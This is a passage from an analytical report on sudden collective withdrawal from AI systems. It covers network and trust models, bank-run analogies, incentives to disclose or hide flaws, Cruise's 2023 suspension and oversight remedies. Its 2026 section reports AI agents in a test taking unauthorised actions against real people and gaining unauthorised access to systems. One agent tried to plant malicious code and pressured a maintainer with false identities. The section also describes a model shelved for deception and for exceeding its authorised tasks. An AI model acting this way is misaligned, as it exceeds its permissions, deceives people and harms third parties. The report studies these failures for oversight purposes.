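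Lera and Haupt simulated networks of 300 members in which a few members had many links and most had few. In one network they varied β from 0.01 to 0.99. Weak complementarity made membership fall in abrupt steps, while strong complementarity made the decline smoother. They then simulated ten networks with β at 0.9. Membership in all ten shrank gradually and then collapsed suddenly, at a different point in each network.

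These results are in some tension, because strong complementarity goes with a smoother decline in the first simulation and a sudden collapse in the second. Both could be right if strong complementarity spreads out the early losses and concentrates the rest in one final collapse. The paper does not reconcile them, and its general conclusion that strong complementarity produces sudden ruptures fits the second simulation better.

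Two measures of the network's structure gave no warning of the collapse. The measure of how strongly the network amplifies a shock declined smoothly throughout, and the measure of how far influence is concentrated in a few members stayed almost flat until the collapse began, when it jumped. Someone who knew every link and payoff could still have calculated when the collapse would happen. A regulator watching an AI system would rarely know these things, but it could ask large customers how good an alternative would have to be before they switched.

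The researchers also fitted the model to six real networks that had lost members, choosing the β that best reproduced the order in which people left:

| Network | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|
| Dentacoin (cryptocurrency project) | 0.06 |
| Salt (cryptocurrency project) | 0.37 |
| WallStreetBets (Reddit group) | 0.47 |
| Sourdough (Reddit group) | 0.84 |
| Data Science (Stack Exchange forum) | 0.89 |
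| Code Review (Stack Exchange forum) | 0.99 |

The two cryptocurrency projects collapsed faster than the Reddit and Stack Exchange communities, so weak complementarity went with faster collapse, as in the first simulation. This may be a coincidence, since there are only six networks and a crash in cryptocurrency prices gave everyone in the two projects a reason to leave at once. Choosing β to fit the data also gave the model an advantage over simple benchmarks, which had no parameters to adjust.

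Customers of an AI system often have no direct links with each other but are connected through the provider's revenue and reputation. The basic model leaves out this connection. Lera and Haupt sketch an extension in which each member also benefits from the average activity of the whole network, and show that this increases amplification. They did not test the extension on real networks.

### Public trust and controversy

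Public anger can shorten the time an official has to decide. Lai and colleagues model how public trust in government AI systems changes together with controversy about them. Their model consists of two equations, in which α, β and A have different meanings from those above:

T_{t+1} = AWT_t + (I − A)T₁ + BS_t

S_{t+1} = μ + Σ_{i=0}^{t} γ^{t−i}(αT_i + βS_i)

In the first equation, T_t lists each person's trust at time t. People partly adopt the trust of those they listen to (W), to a degree that depends on how easily others influence them (A), and partly return to their original level of trust (T₁). Controversy (S) lowers trust, so the entries of B are negative.

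In the second equation, controversy has a constant source, μ. Earlier controversy adds to it at a rate β, and earlier trust adds to it at a rate α. Memories fade more slowly when γ is closer to 1.

The effects of a shock die out if every eigenvalue of the matrix

J = [ AW, B ; αI, (γ + β)I ]

is smaller than 1 in size, where the semicolon separates the upper and lower blocks. Eigenvalues measure how much a disturbance grows or shrinks from one period to the next. In the paper's simulations, the condition amounts to γ + β being less than about 1. With γ at 0.5, for example, trust stops recovering from shocks once β passes roughly 0.50.

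The original level of trust, T₁, does not appear in J, so a highly trusted system can be fragile. Suppose people in one country highly trust a welfare algorithm, but controversies there are self-reinforcing and long remembered, with γ + β at 0.98. In a more sceptical country, γ + β is 0.70. A scandal's effect takes about 34 periods to halve in the trusting country and about two in the sceptical one. Lai and colleagues point out that a quick recovery doesn't show that the algorithm deserves trust, since people may have given up complaining.

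In this model, a single scandal cannot make a stable system unstable, because it changes the current levels of trust and controversy but not J. Only a lasting change, such as media keeping old controversies alive for longer, can make the system unstable. The model therefore describes whether trust recovers but explains little about what sets off a collapse.

Lai and colleagues make the surprising assumption that more trust leads to more controversy later. They reason that people pay more attention to a trusted system and react more strongly when it fails, but they call this a modelling choice rather than an established fact. Under this assumption, controversy fades as trust falls, which helps to limit the damage. If distrust increased controversy instead, the two would reinforce each other in the same equations, and a strong enough effect could prevent recovery even with γ + β below 1.

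People in the model also never change their sources, and all the rates stay constant. The simulations used only five or ten people, and the researchers did not fit any part of the model to data. The two-country example therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how long a real scandal would last.

### What sets the clock

None of these models measures time in days. The timing of a bank run depends on how quickly news spreads, customers can act on it and the bank can raise money.

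On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, announced that it had sold securities at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank*. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure reports that these depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and that the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

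Online banking is only part of the explanation. Rose (2023), in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, compared the episode with the large American runs of 1984 and 2008. Large companies made most of the withdrawals in those runs, and they had been able to move money electronically since the late 1970s. Better technology can therefore explain a large increase in speed only for households and small businesses. Regulators also blamed social media and the connections among many of the uninsured depositors.

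In simulations for *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) had a language model play depositors who could read each other's posts, in networks based partly on Twitter activity in March 2023. With the bank's finances held constant, more connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster. The risk of further failures rose sharply once the rate at which information spilled over from one bank to another reached about 0.10. This figure applies only to their simulation, and nobody can yet measure such a rate in a real banking system.

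The speed of a withdrawal can itself cause a failure. *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard, 2024) explains that a bank that loses deposits slowly has time to borrow elsewhere or sell assets at a reasonable price. Similarly, an AI provider that loses customers over a year can cut costs or find new investors, but if it lost them in a week, it might run out of money first.

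News about an AI system can spread as fast as news about a bank, but most institutions take longer to act on it than depositors do. A depositor can leave almost as soon as they decide to, while a hospital that decides to drop an AI tool may have to serve out a notice period, test a replacement and retrain its staff. During that time the provider keeps receiving payments and may win the hospital back. Other customers may also hear of the decision months before the hospital leaves, so expectations for the provider can collapse well before its revenue does.

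Some customers can leave much faster. A software company that uses a model only through a standard interface can sometimes replace it by changing a setting, and it can automate the change.

Danielsson and Uthemann analyse what automated decision-makers do to a run in financial markets. In their global game, some investors are human and the rest are AI systems. The AI investors' advantage in speed makes the market more fragile. An AI investor that tries to leave always succeeds, while a human succeeds only with probability p, and a human who fails to get out is in the same position as one who stayed. If μ is the share of AI investors, the threshold is

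θ\* = k[(1 − μ)p + μ],

where k is the threshold when everyone can leave at will. Suppose k is 0.75, as in the AI example, and humans succeed 60 per cent of the time. The threshold is 0.45 with only human investors, 0.60 if half of them are AI systems, and 0.75 if all of them are. Slow exits protect a weak market because many of the people who want to leave don't get out in time to cause a collapse.

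As in the standard game, more accurate private information makes a run more abrupt without changing the threshold. Shared information can do more harm because it can bring back the several equilibria of the plain bank model, and AI systems that use similar data and methods, as they often do, are more likely to reach the same view at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. They did not estimate those times from data, but they cite research showing that much simpler trading programs contributed to the 2010 flash crash in the United States. They also expect AI investors to absorb small shocks, which would make markets calmer on ordinary days but make rare crises worse.

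Some AI customers use software that sends each request to whichever model currently offers the best price or performance. If many companies set such software to drop any model on the same security warning list, a provider could lose much of its traffic within minutes of its model being listed. The customers could return just as quickly once the model was off the list. A false alarm would then do little damage, unless the provider had failed in the meantime or lost the confidence of slower-moving customers.

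### Models that nobody can recall

How fast a withdrawal can happen also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or a cloud company controls, and customers use it over the internet. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, so customers can run their own copies.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop its use | The provider, or a government that can give the provider orders | Each organisation that holds a copy |
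| How quickly | Within minutes | As slowly as the slowest holder |
| If the developer fails | The service may end for everyone | Existing copies keep working, without updates from the developer |

A company that runs its own copy of a model has much less reason to worry about other users leaving than a customer of a hosted model, whose service may shut down if they do. If everyone else gave up the model, the company would lose only future versions and outside help with faults, and its copy would gradually fall behind competing models. In Lera and Haupt's terms, the outside alternative would keep improving until it was worth switching.

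Downloaded models are therefore hard for a government to remove. It would have to find every organisation that holds a copy and make each one delete it.

Companies that have built products around a customised copy of a downloaded model would also need time to replace it, because they would have to choose a new model, customise it and test everything again. They could keep the old version running until the replacement was ready, unless the law forbade this. A company that had built just as much on a hosted model would face similar work, but could lose access before finishing.

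Many businesses use published models through a hosting company. The host can switch off its service in minutes, but its customers can move to another host that offers the same model. A ban on such a model would work quickly if a few large hosts obeyed it, though it would miss private copies. Any dangerous flaw would remain in those copies if their owners never heard about it or chose to ignore it.

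### Why trust is harder to regain

If enough institutions stop using an AI system, fixing its original fault may not bring them back. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, means that restoring trust requires better conditions than existed when it was lost.

The earlier example of strategic complementarity shows how hysteresis can arise. An institution's gain from using the system was 4 − 5A, where A is the share of other institutions that have withdrawn. With a variable quality Q in place of the 4, the gain is Q − 5A. If each institution expects the others to carry on as they are, a system that everybody uses (A = 0) loses no one until Q falls below 0. Once everybody has left (A = 1), nobody returns until Q rises above 5. A provider that lost all its customers when Q fell to −1 could restore the original quality of 4 and still attract no one, because the first institution to return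 would get 4 − 5 = −1.

Each institution would gain 4 if they all returned together, so the obstacle is coordination rather than quality. Switching costs widen the gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning. If leaving costs 2 and returning costs another 2, institutions leave when Q falls below −2 and return only when it exceeds 7.

The standard global game does not produce hysteresis. Its institutions look only at the system's current strength and their payoffs, so the threshold is the same whether strength is rising or falling. History matters if institutions base their expectations on what others did last, or if reversing a decision is expensive. The more dynamic models above don't explain recovery either. The game of Angeletos and colleagues ends when the system falls, members who leave Lera and Haupt's network never return, and the equations of Lai and colleagues are linear,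 which rules out hysteresis.

Ercole models doctors deciding whether to adopt an AI tool for the first time. A doctor can reorganise their work around the tool, use it only for small conveniences, or reject it. Reorganising brings a large shared benefit, such as shorter waiting lists, but only if enough colleagues do it too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor who reorganises loses 6 in doing so, gains 1 directly and gains another 10 if the shared benefit arrives, for a net result of 5 with the shared benefit and −5 without it. A doctor who uses the tool only for small conveniences gains 2 either way. If the shared benefit requires 60 per cent adoption, and a partial user counts as a fifth of a full one, at least half of the doctors must reorganise when the rest are partial users. If fewer than half reorganise, they do worse than their colleagues and give up, but if more than half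 do, the others follow them.

Reintroducing a tool after a withdrawal could involve the same problem. The first doctors to return would have to change their routines before the shared benefit came back, so each would prefer that colleagues go first. Ercole suggests introducing a tool to whole clinical teams, so that doctors who depend on each other change together, and paying early adopters until enough others have joined. In the example, the payment would start at 7 per doctor, the difference between −5 and 2, and could stop once half the doctors had reorganised.

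Ercole assumes that the cost of reorganising falls while adoption is above the level needed for the shared benefit, and never rises again. People forget the old way of working, so even a failed attempt to reorganise can make the next one easier. If the same holds for withdrawals, a tool in wide use before a short suspension should be easy to bring back. The assumption becomes less plausible as a suspension gets longer, because staff relearn the old routines and managers may buy something else. The governments that blocked Grok restored it within about three weeks, and Fable 5 returned after 18 days, so neither case shows what happens after a long absence.

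A failed attempt can also damage trust, which may outweigh the lower cost. Doctors in the model reorganise only if they believe the hospital's promise to share the gains. If the hospital breaks that promise, fewer will take part next time. If they never believe it, the tool produces no gains, and they can't find out whether the hospital would have kept its word. Repeated attempts help only if costs fall fast enough relative to doctors' loss of trust. Ercole proposes a contract that fixes each side's share in advance. An AI provider trying to win back hospitals could similarly guarantee compensation for another failure instead of asking them to believe that it had improved.

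Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days in March 2019 but took much longer to let it fly again. The United States cleared it in November 2020 and the European Union in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Much of the delay was for repair rather than a failure to coordinate, because Boeing had to redesign the flight-control software before any regulator could approve the aircraft. Repair does not explain why China took two years longer than the others, but China's trade dispute with the United States and the collapse of air travel during the pandemic might.

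## Whether the threat of sudden withdrawal improves oversight

Customers who leave an AI provider are hard to win back, so providers have a strong reason to keep them. The threat of a run could therefore make providers more careful, but it could also make them hide their mistakes. Some economists think exposure to runs makes banks work better.

### How the right to run disciplines a bank

Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn, in *The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements* (1991), consider a banker who may steal the deposits. Any depositor can pay to investigate whether the banker is about to do so. If depositors shared all losses equally, each would prefer that somebody else pay for the investigation. But if the bank repays depositors in the order they arrive, one who discovers the danger early recovers the full deposit, which makes investigating worth the cost.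 Early withdrawals also warn the other depositors while the bank still has assets.

*Liquidity Risk, Liquidity Creation, and Financial Fragility* (Diamond and Rajan, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which no one has to investigate. The banker in the model is better than anyone else at getting a borrower to repay. In one example, the borrower would repay 1.1 to the banker but only 0.8 to another lender. The banker could therefore promise depositors 1.1, then threaten to stop collecting unless they accept 0.8. A single lender would give in, because 0.8 is all it could get without the banker.

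A crowd of depositors would refuse the lower offer, because each can demand full payment. If the others accept it, a depositor who withdraws gets the full 1.1. If the others all withdraw, the bank's assets fetch 0.8, which pays the first 73 per cent of the queue in full and leaves nothing for anyone who accepted the offer. Withdrawing is better either way, so everyone runs. The new owners of the loan then settle directly with the borrower, and the banker gets nothing. A banker who foresees this never makes the threat, so depositors can rely on the original promise.

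In this model, the threat of a run is enough to discipline banks, and no run ever happens. But Diamond and Rajan assume that everyone knows what the loans will pay. They acknowledge that if loans can lose value unexpectedly, some banks will suffer runs through bad luck, and a bank may do better to raise part of its money from shareholders, who cannot demand it back.

The evidence from real banks is mixed. Calomiris and Joseph Mason (1997) studied the Chicago panic of June 1932 and found that the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived, although depositors had withdrawn money from both. This supports the case for discipline. Silicon Valley Bank is a counterexample. At the end of 2022 its published accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds, almost as much as its capital. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to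 read those accounts, but the run began only in March 2023. The threat of a run had not made the managers careful, and the run itself came too late to correct them.

### What carries over to AI developers

Calomiris and Kahn's argument requires a reward for discovering trouble first. In a hypothetical example, testing an AI tool costs a hospital $40,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a flaw serious enough to make the hospital stop using it. If stopping before other hospitals do saves it $300,000, the test is worth $30,000 on average, so the hospital won't run it. The hospital will run the test if stopping first saves $500,000, because the test is then worth $50,000.

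A head start could be worth the price of the test if the best alternative provider had room for only a few new customers. If hospitals that leave later can switch just as easily, each does better to wait for another to pay for the test. Unfortunately, a valuable head start also gives hospitals a reason to leave on the strength of a rumour.

Diamond and Rajan's argument seems to suit AI better, because customers only have to leave once a problem becomes public and don't have to investigate anything. But the threat of leaving works only if customers can manage without the party they are punishing. A bank's loans already exist, and others can collect most of what borrowers owe. Diamond and Rajan expect runs to be poor discipline for investment banks and venture capital firms, whose value lies mostly in services they have yet to provide. The provider of a hosted model is in a similar position.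 A hospital that leaves gives up future updates and support, so the provider can take the threat less seriously.

The argument that the threat of withdrawal improves oversight is also weaker for large customers, because they negotiate alone. Like the single lender in Diamond and Rajan's example, a large hospital group may accept worse terms rather than lose the service. The threat is most credible where customers can switch models by changing a setting.

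Customers also punish companies mainly for problems that hurt the customers themselves. Few seem to have left Anthropic over the flaw in Claude Fable 5, which mainly threatened other people's software. Protecting outsiders is usually a regulator's job, so it also matters what keeps the regulator diligent.

### Users who watch the regulator

This problem arises in the three-way game of *Trust AI Regulation?*, where regulators are funded only if users adopt AI. The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts, with values from the paper's simulations and a user's loss from unsafe AI set at 0.4:

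| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

The regulator always gets more by not enforcing, so the developer builds an unsafe system, from which it can earn 4 rather than the 3.5 from a safe one. Users learn to stay away, so nobody gains anything.

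Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only for a while. Once enforcement has made developers behave safely, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing. Developers then cut corners again, which makes enforcement worthwhile again. In some simulations this cycle continued indefinitely while users went on trusting the system.

The paper's other remedy is conditional trust, in which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation for enforcement. A regulator that stops enforcing then saves the 0.5 that enforcement costs but loses its funding of 4. If developers are safe, enforcement is worthwhile for the regulator as long as more than an eighth of users (0.5 divided by 4) would stop adopting AI in response. If enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding it protects, conditional trust alone cannot make it worthwhile. Conditional trust can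 then do harm, because users give up systems that would have benefited them even without enforcement.

The model is good evidence that oversight improves when users can revoke their trust, but not that the threat of a run improves it. A user's payoff in the model does not depend on how many others adopt, so nobody has a reason to leave just because others are leaving. The regulator enforces because users respond to its record. If users could also panic, a diligent regulator might lose its funding anyway, so it would have less reason to be diligent. The mechanism also requires a regulator whose funding depends on adoption, whereas many agencies are funded by taxes.

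Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the same game. When GPT-4o played single-round games, conditional trust made users more trusting, and developers and regulators more compliant. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large, which tended to choose trust, safety and enforcement without conditional trust, even when enforcement was expensive, but tended to choose none of them with it.

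The results changed again when the same three players played for ten rounds. Mistral Large's players became mostly cooperative even with conditional trust, while GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so. Both models had the same payoffs, so the difference came from how they responded to them. This is weak evidence about real regulators, but it is a reason not to assume that conditional trust will work regardless of how the players reason.

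### What happens when users stop checking

*Trust or Check?* models users who deal with a developer for ten rounds and can pay to check whether its product is safe. With the paper's numbers, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from each user who adopts the product. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round, after a small fine, from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user drops the product after one round. If all users adopt at first, unsafe development is more profitable only when more than about 89 per cent of them never check. Checking by about 11 per cent of users is therefore enough to remove the incentive for unsafe development, which also protects those who never check.

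Each user would rather leave checking to others. If checking lowers a user's payoff by 1 per round, a user who always checks a safe product gets 3, while one who trusts it without checking gets 4. In the paper's simulations of large populations, developers stayed safe when checking lowered the payoff only slightly. When it lowered the payoff by 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternated. At 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them and adoption collapsed.

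The outcome was less bleak in simulations where users learned by trial and error instead of copying successful users. Occasional experiments kept some users checking, and most developers stayed safe when the cost was 1. When the cost was 2, safety collapsed in these simulations too, unless users and developers experimented much more often.

Users left a product that had actually become unsafe, so the collapse in adoption was not a run. It also did nothing to prevent the harm. The prospect of losing a few vigilant users early had kept developers honest, and that prospect disappeared when everyone trusted the developers.

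A large enough fine could replace the vigilant users. Developing safely lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 per round, so a fine above 0.5 makes it the better choice even if nobody checks. But *Trust or Check?* takes the fine as given, while in *Trust AI Regulation?* the regulator needs a reason to impose it.

### Runs that punish the wrong developer

A threat improves behaviour only if behaving well makes the punishment less likely, but a panic can bring down a sound bank as well as a badly run one.

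Suppose a run would cost an AI developer 100. If careful developers face a 5 per cent chance of a run and careless ones 25 per cent, being careful reduces the expected loss by 20. If rumours raise the careful developer's risk to 20 per cent and leave the careless one's at 25, being careful reduces it by only 5. A developer would therefore spend 10 on safety in the first case but not in the second, even though runs are more likely in the second.

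A developer can also protect itself from runs without making its product any safer, for example by relying on a rich parent company or long contracts. A developer that fears a run may therefore spend money on lawyers and cash reserves before it spends anything on testing.

### Why fear of a run discourages disclosure

Now suppose the developer has found a serious flaw that nobody else knows about. To use invented numbers, disclosing the flaw might start a run that costs the developer 100. Hiding it costs nothing if nobody finds out. There is a 0.3 probability that somebody will, and the developer would then lose 150, because customers would be angry about the concealment as well as the flaw.

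Hiding the flaw has an expected cost of 0.3 × 150 = 45. If p is the chance of a run after disclosure, disclosing has an expected cost of 100p. Disclosure therefore pays only while p is below 45 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how likely it is that the truth will come out:

| Chance that concealment is exposed | Disclosure pays if the chance of a run is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 45% |
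| 50% | 75% |
| 67% or more | Any level |

More severe runs have the opposite effect. If a run caused a loss of 300 and exposed concealment still caused a loss of 150, the limit would fall from 45 to 15 per cent. A more frightening threat of withdrawal therefore encourages honesty only if it raises the penalty for concealment at least as much as the penalty for admitting a flaw.

When a developer publicly announces a flaw, each customer knows that the others have heard about it too. The developer might reasonably fear that customers will withdraw because they expect others to, even if it expects them to forgive the flaw itself.

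The classic reply comes from Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who showed separately in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a sign of bad news if they know the seller has information it could prove. Sellers with fairly good news then disclose it to avoid being confused with those who have the worst, and eventually almost every seller does the same. But this argument fails if buyers can't tell whether the seller has anything to report. A hospital that hears nothing from its AI provider usually can't tell whether the provider found no flaw, never looked for one, or found one and kept quiet.

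The calculation also leaves out the harm that a hidden flaw does to other people. A developer might quietly repair its own model and protect its customers, but competitors with the same flaw would not learn about it.

### Why evaluators and regulators may hold back

An overseer that cares only about the public can face a similar dilemma. Suppose a widely used diagnostic tool has a flaw that will do 10 units of harm. A public warning would end that harm, but it has a 30 per cent chance of starting a run. If the tool disappeared, no competitor could serve all the hospitals at once, and the disruption would do patients 100 units of harm. The expected harm from the warning is therefore 30 units, compared with 10 from the flaw, so a regulator might keep quiet.

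A tool with a tenth as many users might do 1 unit of harm. If its customers could easily move elsewhere, its collapse might also do about 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm from a warning would be only 0.3 and the regulator should issue it. The regulator would then warn the public about small systems but not about large ones, where a flaw does the most damage. Without a warning, a large system can also gain more users, which makes a later warning even harder to issue.

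A credit-rating agency's downgrade can cause the default it predicts. American bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid setting off runs. This lets them be blunt with a bank in private, but depositors can't use the ratings to discipline it.

AI evaluators have another reason to be cautious, because they often depend on developers for access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. The more damage an unfavorable report can do, the less willing a developer will be to let outsiders test its models. A law requiring access would remove much of this problem for official evaluators, but not for private ones that need the developer's business.

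### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise discusses the crash with California's Department of Motor Vehicles |
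| 24 October 2023 | The department suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise halts its driverless cars across the United States |
| Early November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software |
| 19 November 2023 | Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, resigns |
| 10 December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The department said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. The employees did not mention the dragging aloud, but the firm found no proof that they had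 meant to deceive anyone. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Fear for Cruise's reputation played a documented part. Quinn Emanuel found that executives had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision, and it described an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Only two months earlier, California had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco, so the company had much to lose. But Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had kept quiet for fear that customers or regulators would abandon the company together.

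Cruise had already given a federal agency the full video, so exposure was nearly certain, and executives who were thinking clearly about the odds should have described the dragging at once. Fear can make people misjudge such odds, and if it did so here, a harsher threat might have made the executives even more defensive.

The suspension looks like oversight working as intended. The department's main stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. By punishing the omission as well as the crash, the department made concealment riskier for every other company with a permit. But it already had the power to suspend Cruise, and that threat had not been enough to make the company give a full account.

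Cruise's collapse only weakly resembled a run. One state agency made the decisive move, and Cruise stopped its cars elsewhere before other states ordered it to. Its competitor Waymo kept its permits and continued to carry passengers in the same city, so regulators were not abandoning driverless cars in general. When General Motors gave up on the business more than a year later, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably made both problems worse, but General Motors had spent billions of dollars on Cruise before the crash.

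### Bad news that came out in 2026

Three organisations disclosed misbehaviour by AI models within about two weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI published a security disclosure on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its own on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

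AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In ten of these attempts, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

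AISI disclosed the incident a week after discovering it, and criticised itself as well as the models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no system for watching them in real time. Some of its instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. In October it published a further study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

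AISI said it went public to help others learn from the incident. It sells no AI products, so it had no customers to lose, though it could have damaged its relations with the developers whose models it tests. AISI stresses in its report that the models were running without their usual safeguards and that nobody could buy them in that form. These caveats are accurate and important. They would also have reassured the developers' customers, but nothing in the report suggests that AISI softened its findings to prevent a run.

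Concealment would have been difficult in any case, so the chance of exposure in the disclosure calculation was high. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and had contacted strangers. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove the material and warn the people affected.

Anthropic had more to lose because it was a few months from selling shares to the public, but it still reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It later counted four such incidents and gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate them. This is some evidence against the claim that fear of withdrawal keeps developers silent. But the owners of those systems might have discovered the intrusions themselves, and OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier had made Anthropic's less remarkable.

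Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic. In Ramp's data, the share of American businesses paying the company rose slightly in August. But the incidents were a weak test of whether customers would punish a company, because they happened during evaluations and Mythos 5 was available by invitation only, so most customers had no contract for that model to cancel.

OpenAI itself held back one of its models, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped a release planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within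 the tasks it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its own standards. No published evidence appears to show that it feared losing the trust of customers or regulators, though such a fear would have been reasonable after the government's action against Fable 5 in June. Shelving the model was also easier than recalling it would have been, because no hospital or bank yet depended on it. The bad news could delay OpenAI's sales but could not cause a sudden collective withdrawal.

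The public record is a biased sample for judging whether the threat of sudden withdrawal makes developers hide flaws or take more care. It leaves out flaws that developers hid successfully and flaws that they fixed early for fear of losing customers. A better test would compare the flaws that outside evaluators find with those that developers had already reported. If the threat encourages concealment, developers whose customers can leave most easily should have reported a smaller share of the flaws that evaluators find. If it encourages care, evaluators should find fewer serious flaws in those developers' models.

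## Rules that could slow or contain a run on an AI system

Runs can destroy sound systems and give developers a reason to hide flaws, so rules that made runs rarer might improve oversight. But the same rules could also keep unsafe systems in use. Governments and banks have four main remedies for bank runs, and each has a rough counterpart for AI. Nobody appears to have tested these counterparts, and the numbers below are invented.

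| Banking remedy | Nearest AI counterpart | Effect in the global game |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended withdrawals | Notice periods and minimum contract terms | Fewer institutions can leave in time to cause a collapse |
| Deposit insurance | Compensation for customers if the system shuts down | Staying with a system that fails costs less |
| Emergency lending | Temporary money or computing power for the provider | The system can survive losing more supporters |
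| Planned disclosure, such as stress tests | Safety findings released on a schedule or after a scare | Institutions change their beliefs about the system and each other |

### Suspension, insurance and emergency funding

In Diamond's example, the bank could prevent a run by promising to stop paying out after 25 early withdrawals. The other 75 depositors would then get 1.81 each by waiting, however many people joined the queue, so no patient depositor would gain by joining it. The promise works well only if the bank knows how many people will need cash early, because if 40 do, 15 of them won't be able to withdraw it in time.

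Notice periods also slow exits, and slower exits lower the threshold in Danielsson and Uthemann's model. However, a hospital may have to keep using a dangerous tool during the notice period. A contract could avoid this by letting the hospital stop using the tool at once but requiring it to keep paying for 90 days. Some hospitals would refuse to sign such a contract, and regulators could not agree to a delay if the law required them to act.

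The prospect of a suspension can also start a run. Under rules that took effect in 2016, some American money-market funds could block withdrawals or charge for them once the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 per cent of the total. Lei Li and colleagues found in 2021 that during the Covid-19 panic of March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds close to this limit. American regulators removed the link between the limit and these restrictions in 2023. If an AI provider had the right to freeze cancellations in an emergency, customers might similarly leave when they expected a freeze.

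Deposit insurance pays depositors even if the bank fails. If a similar scheme paid each customer 2 when an AI system shut down, the loss from staying too long would fall from 3 to 1 and the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. Private insurers are reluctant to cover a failure that affects thousands of customers at once, so a large scheme would probably need government backing.

Compensation can also protect harmful systems. Suppose a tool causes each hospital 0.5 in expected harm, whether or not it survives. Without compensation the threshold is 0.875, so a tool of strength 0.80 falls. With compensation the threshold is 0.75 and the tool survives. The hospitals still gain 0.5 each from using it, but this calculation leaves out any harm to patients that the hospitals do not pay for. The scheme could refuse to pay when a regulator shuts a system down on safety grounds, but customers would then have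 a strong reason to leave at the first rumour of a safety problem. Insured customers also have less reason to check a product.

In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot advised central banks to lend freely in a panic, at a high interest rate, to anyone who can offer good security. A government or cloud company could similarly make emergency loans of money or computing power to an AI provider that was losing customers. If the loan let a system of strength 0.70 survive losing another 10 per cent of its supporters, its strength would rise to 0.80, above the threshold of 0.75. Customers who knew the loan was available would be less inclined to leave, so the provider might never have to draw on it.

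A lender with good collateral can expect to get its money back, but a provider can be financially sound and still sell a dangerous product. The lender would therefore need someone else to judge the product's safety, probably within days and while the facts were in dispute. A provider that expected to be rescued would also have less reason to be careful. A loan can't replace a licence, so lending helps only when customers are leaving by choice.

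### Why a fallback model may not prevent runs

Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready to take over. The earlier formula for the threshold assumed that an institution gets nothing by withdrawing. If withdrawing pays w, an institution at the cutoff is indifferent when

bθ\* − c(1 − θ\*) = w, which gives θ\* = (c + w)/(b + c).

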